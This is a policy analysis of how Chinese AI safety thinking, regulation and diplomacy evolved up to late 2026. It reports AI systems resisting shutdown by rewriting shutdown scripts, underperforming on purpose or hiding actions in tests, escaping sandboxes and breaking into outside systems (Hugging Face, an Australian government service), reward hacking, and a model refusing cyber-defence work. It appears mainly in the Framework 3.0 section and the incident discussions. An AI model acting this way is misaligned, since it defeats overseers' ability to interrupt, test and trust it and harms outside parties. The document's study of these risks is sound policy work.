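ChatGPT had more effect on the Chinese debate than any single accident. It did no great harm, but it showed people who had dismissed general-purpose AI that the technology could work, which made earlier warnings about extreme risks easier to believe. According to Sheehan, these risks were still marginal to Chinese policy in 2022. In the first half of 2023, senior scientists began to discuss them publicly, and a Beijing institute held a full day of talks on frontier safety with Western researchers. Yao had been raising the subject for three years, but he now did so more often and more urgently.

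By 2026, specific AI capabilities were causing concern. In *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), Tsinghua University reports that Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and their foreign colleagues met in London and agreed that, within a year, people with minimal technical skill would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had at the time. They expected biological misuse to follow soon after. They treated these dangers as a warning of others to come, including loss of control over autonomous systems, and asked states to protect critical infrastructure.

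About six weeks later, the chair's statement that China issued at WAIC addressed the threat to infrastructure. Yao had signed the London text, and during the conference he opened CnAISDA's closed dialogue on the same subject. He may have carried the concern from one meeting to the other. But the two governments were already quarrelling over the cyber capabilities of frontier models, so the drafters would have known about the risk without him.

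Chinese models have such capabilities too. Zhou Li reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 and beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on part of CyberGym, a test of how well a model reasons about weaknesses in software. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August, after the conference, so it may have influenced what officials said in the autumn but not what Xi said in July.

Two Party journals show how quickly the tone changed. In June 2026 *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, printed an article in which Yang Jianlei described panic about "machines replacing humans" as a fog that could lead to strategic misjudgement. "Replacing humans" may refer to jobs as well as to human survival. Yang argues that AI has no consciousness or will of its own and remains a tool of production, an argument that applies to both.

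In November, *Qiushi* itself published an essay by Qing Yuan that made a very different argument. Qing Yuan writes that criminals used AI during 2026 to run automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities worldwide. Frontier models, the essay continues, already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to have appeared in such an authoritative outlet.

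Different people wrote the June and November texts, so they do not show one person changing his mind, and the Party allows its journals some variety. Still, the essay mentions specific attacks from that year, which suggests they had made the subject more urgent. Its claim about models escaping constraints resembles a line in the Shanghai Consensus, published 16 months earlier. In those months, Qing Yuan could have picked up the idea from Chinese scientists, from American companies' own reports of deceptive models, or from the press.

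The essay came out on 16 November, a normal publication day for the twice-monthly *Qiushi*, and three days before Xi met Trump again, this time in Shenzhen. It could have been a signal to Washington, but the timing is only weak evidence of that. The essay also accuses unnamed countries of treating AI as a security weapon and breaking up its supply chains, which would be a strange way to prepare for a friendly meeting.

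Events explain the keynote less well. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, refer to months of news stories about models "going rogue", which ended with American AI executives calling for slower development in the summer and autumn. Some of this came after the keynote on 17 July. If Rebecca Arcesati is right that Xi raised loss of control with the Politburo in January, he was worried before most of it. However, Sheehan told Thompson that China's leaders judge each new piece of evidence without assuming that it points towards AGI. Such leaders should react more to incidents than to theory, so smaller incidents before July could have mattered together even if no single one did.

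### Jobs, public opinion and Party control

There is little sign of a rise in public fear of an AI catastrophe, which could also have pushed the leadership. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024. Four-fifths expected AI to do more good than harm, and 7.5 per cent disagreed. Students at China's two best universities are a poor sample of the country, but they are the group most likely to have heard the scientists' arguments.

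In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan finds that fear of losing jobs to AI rose sharply over two years among ordinary people and policy experts, and apparently among senior officials. This fear probably explains the point on employment in the chair's statement. But it would not have led anyone to write about loss of control, and Xi's keynote did not mention unemployment.

Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's pursuit of AI cannot be separated from the need to preserve the Party's control. That need explains why words such as "controllable" are so common in Chinese policy, and it would make any technology that acts by itself unwelcome. But the Party wanted control just as much in 2019, so Puel's argument cannot explain a change between then and 2026. It also does not explain why Qing Yuan wrote about the survival of humanity instead of the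 stability of the state.

### Direction and timing

Chinese scientists did most to set the direction. They were describing loss of control before 2023, when Chinese models were behind and Washington had not yet popularized the subject. A phrase from their committee later appeared in Xi's speeches. Concern grew between 2022 and 2025, while China was still catching up, which suggests that it did not depend on having powerful models. Foreign scientists and summits helped by giving the Chinese experts allies and giving officials a diplomatic reason to listen.

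ChatGPT and the approaching Bletchley summit best explain why the leadership first endorsed human control of AI in 2023. DeepSeek's success probably explains why the Politburo returned to AI in April 2025, though CnAISDA's debut and the American withdrawal fell in the same few weeks and may have contributed. The evidence for July 2026 is only correlational. Kimi K3, the planned dialogue with Washington, the founding of WAICO and the alarm about cyberattacks all came within about two months of the keynote, and any one of them might have been enough to prompt the change.

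Carnegie's researchers, including Sheehan and Singer, have written the fullest accounts of how expert opinion reached policy. They were not entirely outsiders, since Carnegie ran a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with Concordia AI and Tsinghua during WAIC 2025. Singer and colleagues also relied on dozens of interviews, and people who have spent years lobbying a government tend to believe they influenced it. CnAISDA called for early warning in February 2025 and the Politburo did the same in April, but this is probably a coincidence. The Party plenum had used the same term for biological threats the previous summer, and Chinese officials routinely apply it to disasters.

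## Whether regulation and company practice followed

After the 2026 conference, Alvin Wang Graylin believed that Chinese regulators still used "safety" to mean control of information. In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, he writes that developers treat safety as compliance with government rules, which they already find burdensome, and seldom as a research priority of their own. They paid little attention to weapons misuse and hardly any to loss of control.

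Several people told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners. People who want American chips have an obvious reason to say this. But anyone who argues this also concedes that safety work is among the first things a laboratory cuts when it runs short.

### Rules and tests before the keynote

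Most of the rules that regulators had made binding by July 2026 support Graylin's view. The 2023 rules on generative AI require checks before and after a model's public release, focusing on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive output. In 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* noted that the internet regulator, the CAC, was in no hurry to add further binding law. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the clause as mainly a policy signal that gives developers no new duties.

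China has no general AI law. Zhang Linghan, the law professor who spoke at the 2024 safety forum, denies that AI legislation has stalled. In essays summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, she argues that legislators are adding AI provisions to existing laws, such as the road traffic law. This approach suits self-driving cars, but no existing statute is an obvious place for a rule about models that copy themselves.

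State-backed testers had similar priorities. Four days before Xi's speech, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had started building a benchmark for large models to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (made-up answers). According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the results CAICT published in 2025 covered a narrower range of topics than before, leaving out several including "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity".

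CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about chemical and biological misuse at the 2025 safety plenary. Later that year, the institute acknowledged in a long report on AI safety that AGI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises the reasoning). CAICT also found a more immediate danger, which was that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

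Chinese companies disclosed little about their safety testing. Concordia AI found in 2025 that three of 13 Chinese frontier developers had published details of their safety assessments. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave DeepSeek a failing grade. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also failed xAI of the United States and Mistral of France, so poor safety practice is not unique to China.

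### A framework that got there first

The best evidence against Graylin's account of the regulators comes from the national AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has published a new version every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance.

| Version | Released | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | A future possibility: AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
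| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | The same danger after a sudden "leap" in intelligence; a new principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Also a present problem: reported cases of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities or broke out of test environments |

On paper, regulation addressed loss of control before the conference's main stage did. Regulators wrote about AI competing with humans for control almost two years before Xi said *shikong* (loss of control) in Shanghai, and ten months before Premier Li Qiang gave a WAIC speech that named no specific risk.

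Version 1.0 listed loss of control as an extreme case among "derivative" risks, alongside job losses, data centres' electricity use and students' overreliance on AI. The second version added more practical measures, including kill switches and a way to return to an earlier version of a model. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the drafters' explanation that breakthroughs such as reasoning models had been "beyond expectation". The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the new principle to threats to human survival.

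TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a regulatory text issued less than two months after Xi's keynote, draws directly on the speech. Its fifth principle repeats Xi's list of remedies and his phrase about human control almost word for word. The framework also sets out to answer four "questions of the times", evidently the four with which Xi opened his speech.

The more important additions, which do not come from the speech, are in the preface. There the drafters write that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models optimise and recursively improve themselves, and ask whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control. Zheng Nanning described the danger in very similar words on his slide at WAIC in 2025, but the expressions are common, so the drafters may not have taken them from him.

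They then list "behaviour departing from expectations" among the faults of models themselves. To finish a task, a model may break rules, obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers or refuse its user's instructions. The drafters give three kinds of case from industry reports:

- Some models, told to shut down, rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
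- Some noticed that they were in a test and performed worse on purpose, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

The last item fits a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The drafters conclude that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt an AI system and whether safety tests work at all.

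This partly settles Rebecca Arcesati's doubt about the phrase "inherent risks" in Xi's keynote. The CAC now clearly uses the term to cover a model that won't switch off. It still uses the term for a model that attackers can trick into producing illegal information, and for a supply chain that "individual countries" cut off through export controls. An official who cares only about censorship or chips can therefore implement parts of the framework in good faith and ignore the rest.

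The drafters call promoting innovation the "first priority". On catastrophic risk, they promise only to study norms that countries could agree on.

### A yardstick without force

Companies do not have to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies, and that companies which follow it voluntarily will win users' trust (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). The framework can still influence a company that needs a regulator's goodwill, but Wen did not describe a penalty for falling short.

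Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) treated version 2.0 of the framework as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps of regulation. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group for AI safety standards, chaired by Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber-emergency team and a police research institute, among other bodies. According to Concordia AI, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting.

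TC260's priorities for the year were more practical: agents, guardrails, chatbots that imitate people, ways of grading applications and companies, and data protection. A 90-page TC260 report on agents identifies 11 threats. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that most are near-term problems such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools, but that the report's measures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

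Rules for agents have gone furthest. In May 2026, the CAC and two other bodies issued guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Users have the right to know about an agent's decisions and the final say over them, and an agent may not exceed the authority it has been given. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. An ordinary business would want its software supplier to accept these duties, which probably explains why regulators could impose them so quickly.

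Chinese officials gave several warnings about AI within about a week in September 2026. Concordia AI reported on 10 September that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. Three days later the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. The regulator's warning applies to any powerful model, including Chinese ones, but Chen's is about foreign models, so the government could respond to it by strengthening its networks without placing any requirements on Chinese developers.

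That month, Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at a CAC support centre, said that China's compliance testing still lacked regular professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and whether guardrails hold up, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). If testers do not yet routinely check guardrails, they are unlikely to be checking whether a model hides its abilities, which is much harder.

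### Developers since July

Some developers changed their practices in the months after the conference, mostly those whose models had become good at hacking. Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3 in August, holding back the weights for two weeks, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

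*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of such attacks. That requirement does not expire. A two-week delay gives defenders time to find and repair holes before attackers have the same model. After that everyone has it, including attackers whose targets have not made the repairs. Still, a Chinese company had publicly delayed a flagship model on safety grounds, which is evidence against the idea that laboratories do only what the rules require.

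Moonshot AI had reason to act after its Kimi K3 model escaped in August from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) belonging to the British AI Security Institute. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, attributes the finding to the American company Frontier Security and says the model exploited a loophole during cybersecurity testing. By late October, Concordia AI had reported that Kimi had curbed offensive cyber use. Such curbs do not apply to downloaded copies.

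ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made the largest organisational change. On 13 October its research unit, Seed, announced a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory. The department absorbed the existing Responsible AI team and some staff from the chatbot team, and AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that it was seeking ten more researchers worldwide. Its work ranges from specifying how models should behave to monitoring them after release, and its aims include preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

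*字节Seed单设安全部门* (郑) notes that ByteDance has not disclosed whether the department takes part in decisions to release a model, or whether it can demand more tests or suspend a feature. The article also gives a commercial reason for the change. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 382 million active users in June. Customers who are happy to let a model write a paragraph may not let it into their company's systems. They want clear permissions, a record of what it did and a way to deal with mistakes. The May rules on agents call for similar measures, so regulation and the market both encouraged them.

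DeepSeek's record is mixed. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a recent paper warning that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy", and Concordia AI has reported on the company's efforts against reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by cheating on its task. These efforts bear on loss of control more directly than any restriction on computer hacking does, because they deal with models that do something other than what people wanted, but they also improve the product.

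Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, felt less urgency and wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating. Thorbecke quotes him as saying that developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks". Kimi K3's behaviour in August suggests that at least one Chinese developer was already advanced enough to face such risks.

These changes are hard to credit to WAIC. Z.ai gave its model's hacking ability as the reason for the delay, and the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed developers everywhere. Xi's speech may have made it easier for a company to explain caution to its investors, but the companies would probably have had to do something about hacking even without it.

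### Two visitors to the same conference

Paul Triolo, who also attended the 2026 conference, wrote a much more hopeful account than Graylin's, and both appear in the same collection. Triolo thinks Beijing was spreading AI safety work across a network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies, as it does with semiconductors and quantum technology. In his view, foreigners had therefore spent two years asking the wrong question when they asked where China's AI safety institute was.

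He saw a division of labour in the network, in which Shanghai AI Lab builds the testing tools and institutes in Beijing work more on which dangers to test for. The lab's OpenCompass platform runs hundreds of benchmarks on open and proprietary models, and at the conference Zhou Bowen presented a single process for testing a model's abilities, safety and conduct as an agent throughout its life. Because the lab also trains large models, its staff understand internal workings that outside testers rarely see. In Beijing, Tsinghua develops international evaluation standards, and Zeng Yi's institute has a benchmark, ForesightSafety Bench, as part of research that extends to catastrophic and existential risks.

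Graylin and Triolo were largely describing different people. Triolo's evidence comes from evaluators, and Graylin's from developers and from contacts around the regulators. Both accounts can be true, because a country can have excellent evaluators while its developers work only on what they are tested for. Each also concedes much of the other's case. Graylin notes that loss of control is gaining attention in some safety institutions, while Triolo finds little public sign that Shanghai AI Lab can demand early access to a company's model, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's approval.

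Triolo and Graylin disagree about whether the regulators' idea of *anquan* is widening beyond control of information. Triolo thought it was, and Framework 3.0, published two months later, supports his view, since in it the CAC's own committee described models that sabotage their shutdown scripts. Graylin has been more accurate about the companies. He predicted that proposals about loss of control would make little progress but that work against bad actors in cyber, biology and chemistry might get further, and most of what developers announced that autumn was aimed at bad actors.

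The two groups may not stay separate. Zhou now leads both the laboratory that Triolo admired most and the working group that writes national safety standards, so tests that begin as research in Shanghai could become requirements for companies. This is awkward because the laboratory also develops models, and Zhou could end up setting standards for its competitors.

### Nobody can insist on a test

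No Chinese institution is publicly known to have the legal power to test a frontier model for catastrophic risks before its release. The state can already require companies to undergo security assessments, but these focus on content, such as criticism of the Party, and there is no established procedure for a model that can copy itself to other machines.

The developments of autumn 2026 partly closed this gap. Xi's list of remedies in July had left out testing, but an official involved in the framework told state media in September that assessment should combine companies' own checks, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. The framework is voluntary, so this system is too. The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments, and that China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has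 advocated. CAICT's 2026 tests are also voluntary, so a company that expects to do badly can choose not to take part. Companies register to have their models assessed, and CAICT then issues certificates and publicises results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

The gap matters most for open-weight models because developers cannot fix every copy after release, as version 3.0 acknowledges. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, found that China has no adequate mechanism for assessing the risks of open-source models or tracking how far they spread. They did not think such models urgently needed regulation yet, but they proposed a permanent assessment centre in case capabilities rose sharply. New export controls on AI, which Concordia AI covered in October, give the Chinese government some say over what leaves the country. But these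 controls govern who may receive a technology, so a model can be cleared for export without anyone testing whether it can be switched off.

Only legislation could give a tester the right to insist on testing a model. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI affairs, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law. Scholars have been drafting such a law for years, and the two leading groups both took up extreme risks in early 2026. One of them, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants rules against "catastrophic crises" that might result from a technical loss of control or from failures that spread between systems. Under its published outline, developers would do the monitoring and assessment themselves.

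## What the change means for international safety cooperation

WAIC has produced one new international organisation and ideas for reducing the danger from AI. The United States does not belong to the organisation, and few of the people who heard the ideas in Shanghai had the authority to accept them for the US government. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but they reached the agreement in Washington, and the Americans had proposed it.

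### WAICO and the United Nations

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference. Representatives of 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's keynote. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia as founders alongside China, and Graylin and colleagues add Belarus and Serbia.

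The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental body whose mandate includes safety, since its aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". But in his keynote, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and cooperation centres with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the African Union. The training is more likely to teach officials how to use AI models than how to check whether a model helps people build weapons.

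Soon after the conference, Graylin listed WAICO's first substantive work programme among the things to watch over the next 90 days. By early December, WAICO did not appear to have published one.

The United Nations (UN) has also opened a new forum. On 6 and 7 July, less than two weeks before the WAICO signing, it held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the first meeting of all UN members devoted to the subject. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, promoted a Global Fund for AI there that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. More than 20 countries had also nominated centres for a UN-supported training network.

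Some observers see WAICO as a rival to all this. They think China wants to set standards and create dependencies before the UN agrees on anything binding, and that the absence of Western democracies is deliberate. A ministry that trained its staff on Chinese models, rented Chinese computing power and adopted Chinese technical standards would find it expensive to switch suppliers later. China's earlier statements give this view some support. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, as MIRI quotes it, backed discussions "within the United Nations framework" on a new institution to govern AI, but three years later China founded one outside that framework.

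Others think the two efforts fit together, because WAICO's programme of training, data and computing power closely matches the proposed UN fund. Guterres seems to agree. He attended the signing and told the conference that WAICO was a "natural development" of Xi's initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But in the same speech he said that "a handful of countries" could not govern AI. WAICO's founders make up about 15 per cent of the UN's membership.

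Graylin thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO will do. He advises Western governments to take part in a limited way, as observers or in technical work on testing, because a boycott would leave capacity building, the subject poorer countries care about most, to China. The more than 1,500 submissions to the Geneva meeting support him on what those countries care about. Most of the non-governmental groups put safety first, but governments put capacity building first, so WAICO will be giving its members what they asked for if it spends its early years on training.

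Which view is right matters less for catastrophic risk, because WAICO cannot make rules for American laboratories and China is probably the only founder whose companies build models near the frontier. The burden of a strict rule would therefore fall almost entirely on Chinese companies. The other members have some influence as customers. Graylin found that Chinese developers earn little at home from text models and get a growing share of their revenue abroad. If several WAICO members refused to buy services from a developer that had not published its safety tests, the developer would have a commercial reason to publish them. There is no sign yet that members plan to do this.

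### Fewer Americans with a mandate

WAIC's speakers used to include current senior staff from American companies. Harry Shum spoke for Microsoft in 2018, Elon Musk for Tesla in 2019 and Yann LeCun for Meta in 2023. Chris Meserole, whose Frontier Model Forum represents AI developers, attended a side forum in 2024. But Eric Schmidt, the best-known American on the main stage in 2025, had stopped running Google long before. Alondra Nelson, who spoke at Concordia AI's forum in 2026, is an academic, and Graylin and Triolo attended as think-tank fellows.

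These are only the prominent names, and companies may have sent staff who did not speak. Members of an American delegation also attended a closed dialogue on frontier AI held in 2026 by CnAISDA, China's network of safety institutions. But most of the Americans who came could speak freely because they did not represent a company or government. They could explain American thinking and take ideas home, but they could not promise that a company would share a test or that a government would answer a call.

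Graylin says the Chinese participants he met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its word. Several remarked that AI diplomacy had no equivalent of Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state who negotiated the opening to China in the 1970s and was respected by both sides. Graylin himself complains that Washington lacks both officials who could carry out a technical arrangement with China and a political coalition that would keep it going.

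More Americans at the trade fair might have helped with the technical side of cooperation, since people who have compared their tests in person can more easily agree later on what counts as a bad result. Their presence would not have created a coalition in Congress. The loss was limited, because the American government still proposed an alert system two months later, though without agreed definitions.

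### What people proposed in Shanghai

The 2025 Action Plan suggested that countries recognise one another's safety assessments. Graylin heard the idea again in 2026, combined with shared sets of tests. Under such an arrangement, American and Chinese testers could give every new frontier model the same tasks, such as breaking into a simulated power company network, and each government would accept the other's results. The United States would have to trust testers such as Shanghai AI Lab, which builds models itself. China would have to get its testers access to companies' unreleased models, and there is little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab has the legal authority to demand it.

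The plan could also fail because of what the tests contain. A realistic test of whether a model can attack a power company includes a realistic way to attack one. Neither government would want to give the other that information, so they might share only the least important tests. And if the tests leaked to developers, they could train their models to pass them.

Several people told Graylin, unprompted, that they wanted an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), possibly linked to the UN. He calls this the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation he found. The IAEA publishes safety standards, which governments mostly follow by choice, and sends inspectors to check that nuclear material is where governments say it is. Setting similar standards for AI would require American and Chinese experts to agree on how to test a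 model, while inspections would require laboratories in both countries to let foreigners examine their systems.

AI would be much harder to inspect than uranium. Inspectors can detect a theft of uranium by weighing what remains, but someone can steal a model by copying it, which leaves the original unchanged. Graylin reports that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on foreign chips, which they reach through partners in other countries, so an inspector who visited only data centres in China could miss the training. A standard without inspectors avoids these problems but requires each side to trust what the other reports.

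The proposal Graylin found most practical came from a session on cooperation over artificial general intelligence. It was modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of near-collisions between their warships. The two navies promised to keep their distance, to use agreed signals and not to practise attacks on each other's ships. Officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, and neither side had to trust the other's intentions.

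Speakers at the session borrowed a second idea from private international law, the rules that decide which country's law applies when, say, a couple marry in one country and divorce in another. Those rules work even when the countries' marriage laws differ. The speakers argued that China and the United States could likewise keep their own AI regulations and agree only on how the two systems connect. They would need a shared list of incident types, a common reporting form, and thresholds for deciding which incidents were urgent.

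This is attractive because it requires little of either government. But both crews can see a collision at sea, whereas a model that escapes from a test may be visible only to the company that built it. The company would have to tell its own government first, and it might prefer not to. The list of incidents would also revive the problem of *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. A Chinese official might want to report a foreign chatbot that spread forbidden political content, but an American official would not regard that as an incident.

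The Carnegie Endowment had held a workshop on early warning and crisis contacts with Concordia AI and Tsinghua University a year earlier, during WAIC 2025. A crisis contact is useful when one side sees something alarming and does not know whether the other side intended it. If a Chinese model attacked an American hospital network, Washington would want to know within hours whether the Chinese state was behind it. China would have to admit that it had lost track of a model, or say honestly that it did not know. The United States would have to reveal that the attack had worked. Each government would also need an official on the other side who was authorised to talk. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

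On a panel at the 2026 conference, Triolo suggested that other countries might in time adopt an idea that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed for American AI companies. The idea is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes rules for its members and enforces them. American companies would have to accept discipline from their rivals. A Chinese version would probably be self-regulation in name only, because the existing company pledges came through CAICT, a government-affiliated institute.

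Matt Sheehan's distinction between "safety by agreement" and "safety in parallel" helps sort these proposals. Under safety by agreement, each country restrains its laboratories because the other has promised to do the same. Both need a way to detect cheating, and the arrangement may collapse as soon as one suspects the other. Under safety in parallel, each country regulates its own laboratories for its own protection, and the two share methods that work. Geoffrey Hinton's proposal at WAIC 2025 was a form of safety in parallel.

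Safety in parallel suits two governments that distrust each other, since neither loses much if the other does nothing. But it works only if both want to regulate. A government that thinks a safety test will make its companies lose their lead won't require one just because its rival has a good test. The incident list and the crisis contact would work with or without an agreement, but IAEA-style inspection makes sense only with one.

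### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The governments' own talks moved faster than anything at the conference.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to new talks on AI safety |
| 20 September | The US proposes an alert system for AI incidents |
| September | The first AI dialogue takes place during trade talks in the US |
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce a regular dialogue and an incident channel |
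| 10 November | The US names testing before release as a topic |
| 16 November | The US tightens limits on China's access to AI chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| Mid-December | Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami |

American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, and that November Xi and Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. When the talks resumed, some former American officials valued them mainly because they expected Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chinese officials can also read that article, which appeared in the South China Morning Post, and may therefore be less willing to discuss vulnerabilities.

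Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent left chip export controls out of the proposal. China accepted within a week, which is notable because Graylin had found in Shanghai that export controls and blacklists were the main Chinese grievance. People there asked him to get Chinese companies off American lists more often than they asked for anything related to safety.

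*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the first exchange took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry. This puts AI risk in front of senior officials who meet often, but it also puts it alongside tariffs. A negotiator unhappy about soybean trade could hold back a meeting on AI, and trade officials lack the expertise to tell whether a model has hidden its abilities in a test.

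Xi then made a state visit to Washington. In Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese side described a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The White House announced the same two things but called the technology "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers because he dislikes "artificial intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two texts side by side, and they otherwise match almost word for word. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese version kept the old one. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. If a later agreement limits "super intelligence", the two governments could disagree about whether it covers an ordinary chatbot.

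EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who will staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The shared vocabulary proposed in Shanghai was meant to fill these gaps.

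Two cases from 2026 show how hard it is to decide which AI incidents one country should warn another about. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's personal records. The incident involved an American model in a third country and did no known harm, so it is far from obvious that China should have received a warning. In the other case, OpenAI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face. As Kristy Loke recounts in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, the defenders turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after an American model refused to help with cyber defence. China had no part in the attack but could still have been drawn into it, for example if investigators had found traces of the Chinese model on Hugging Face's systems and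 wrongly concluded that China was involved.

In November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the agenda. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. China's public summary did not list those topics. Xi's keynote and the chair's statement had both left out pre-release testing in July, so the American agenda went further than the Shanghai texts on this point.

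Trump himself sounded less keen. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he said the United States opposed global regulation of AI. That rules out a global AI agency modelled on the IAEA while he is in office, though not necessarily a channel between two countries.

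When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He had used almost the same words at WAIC. According to a Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Trump asked for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

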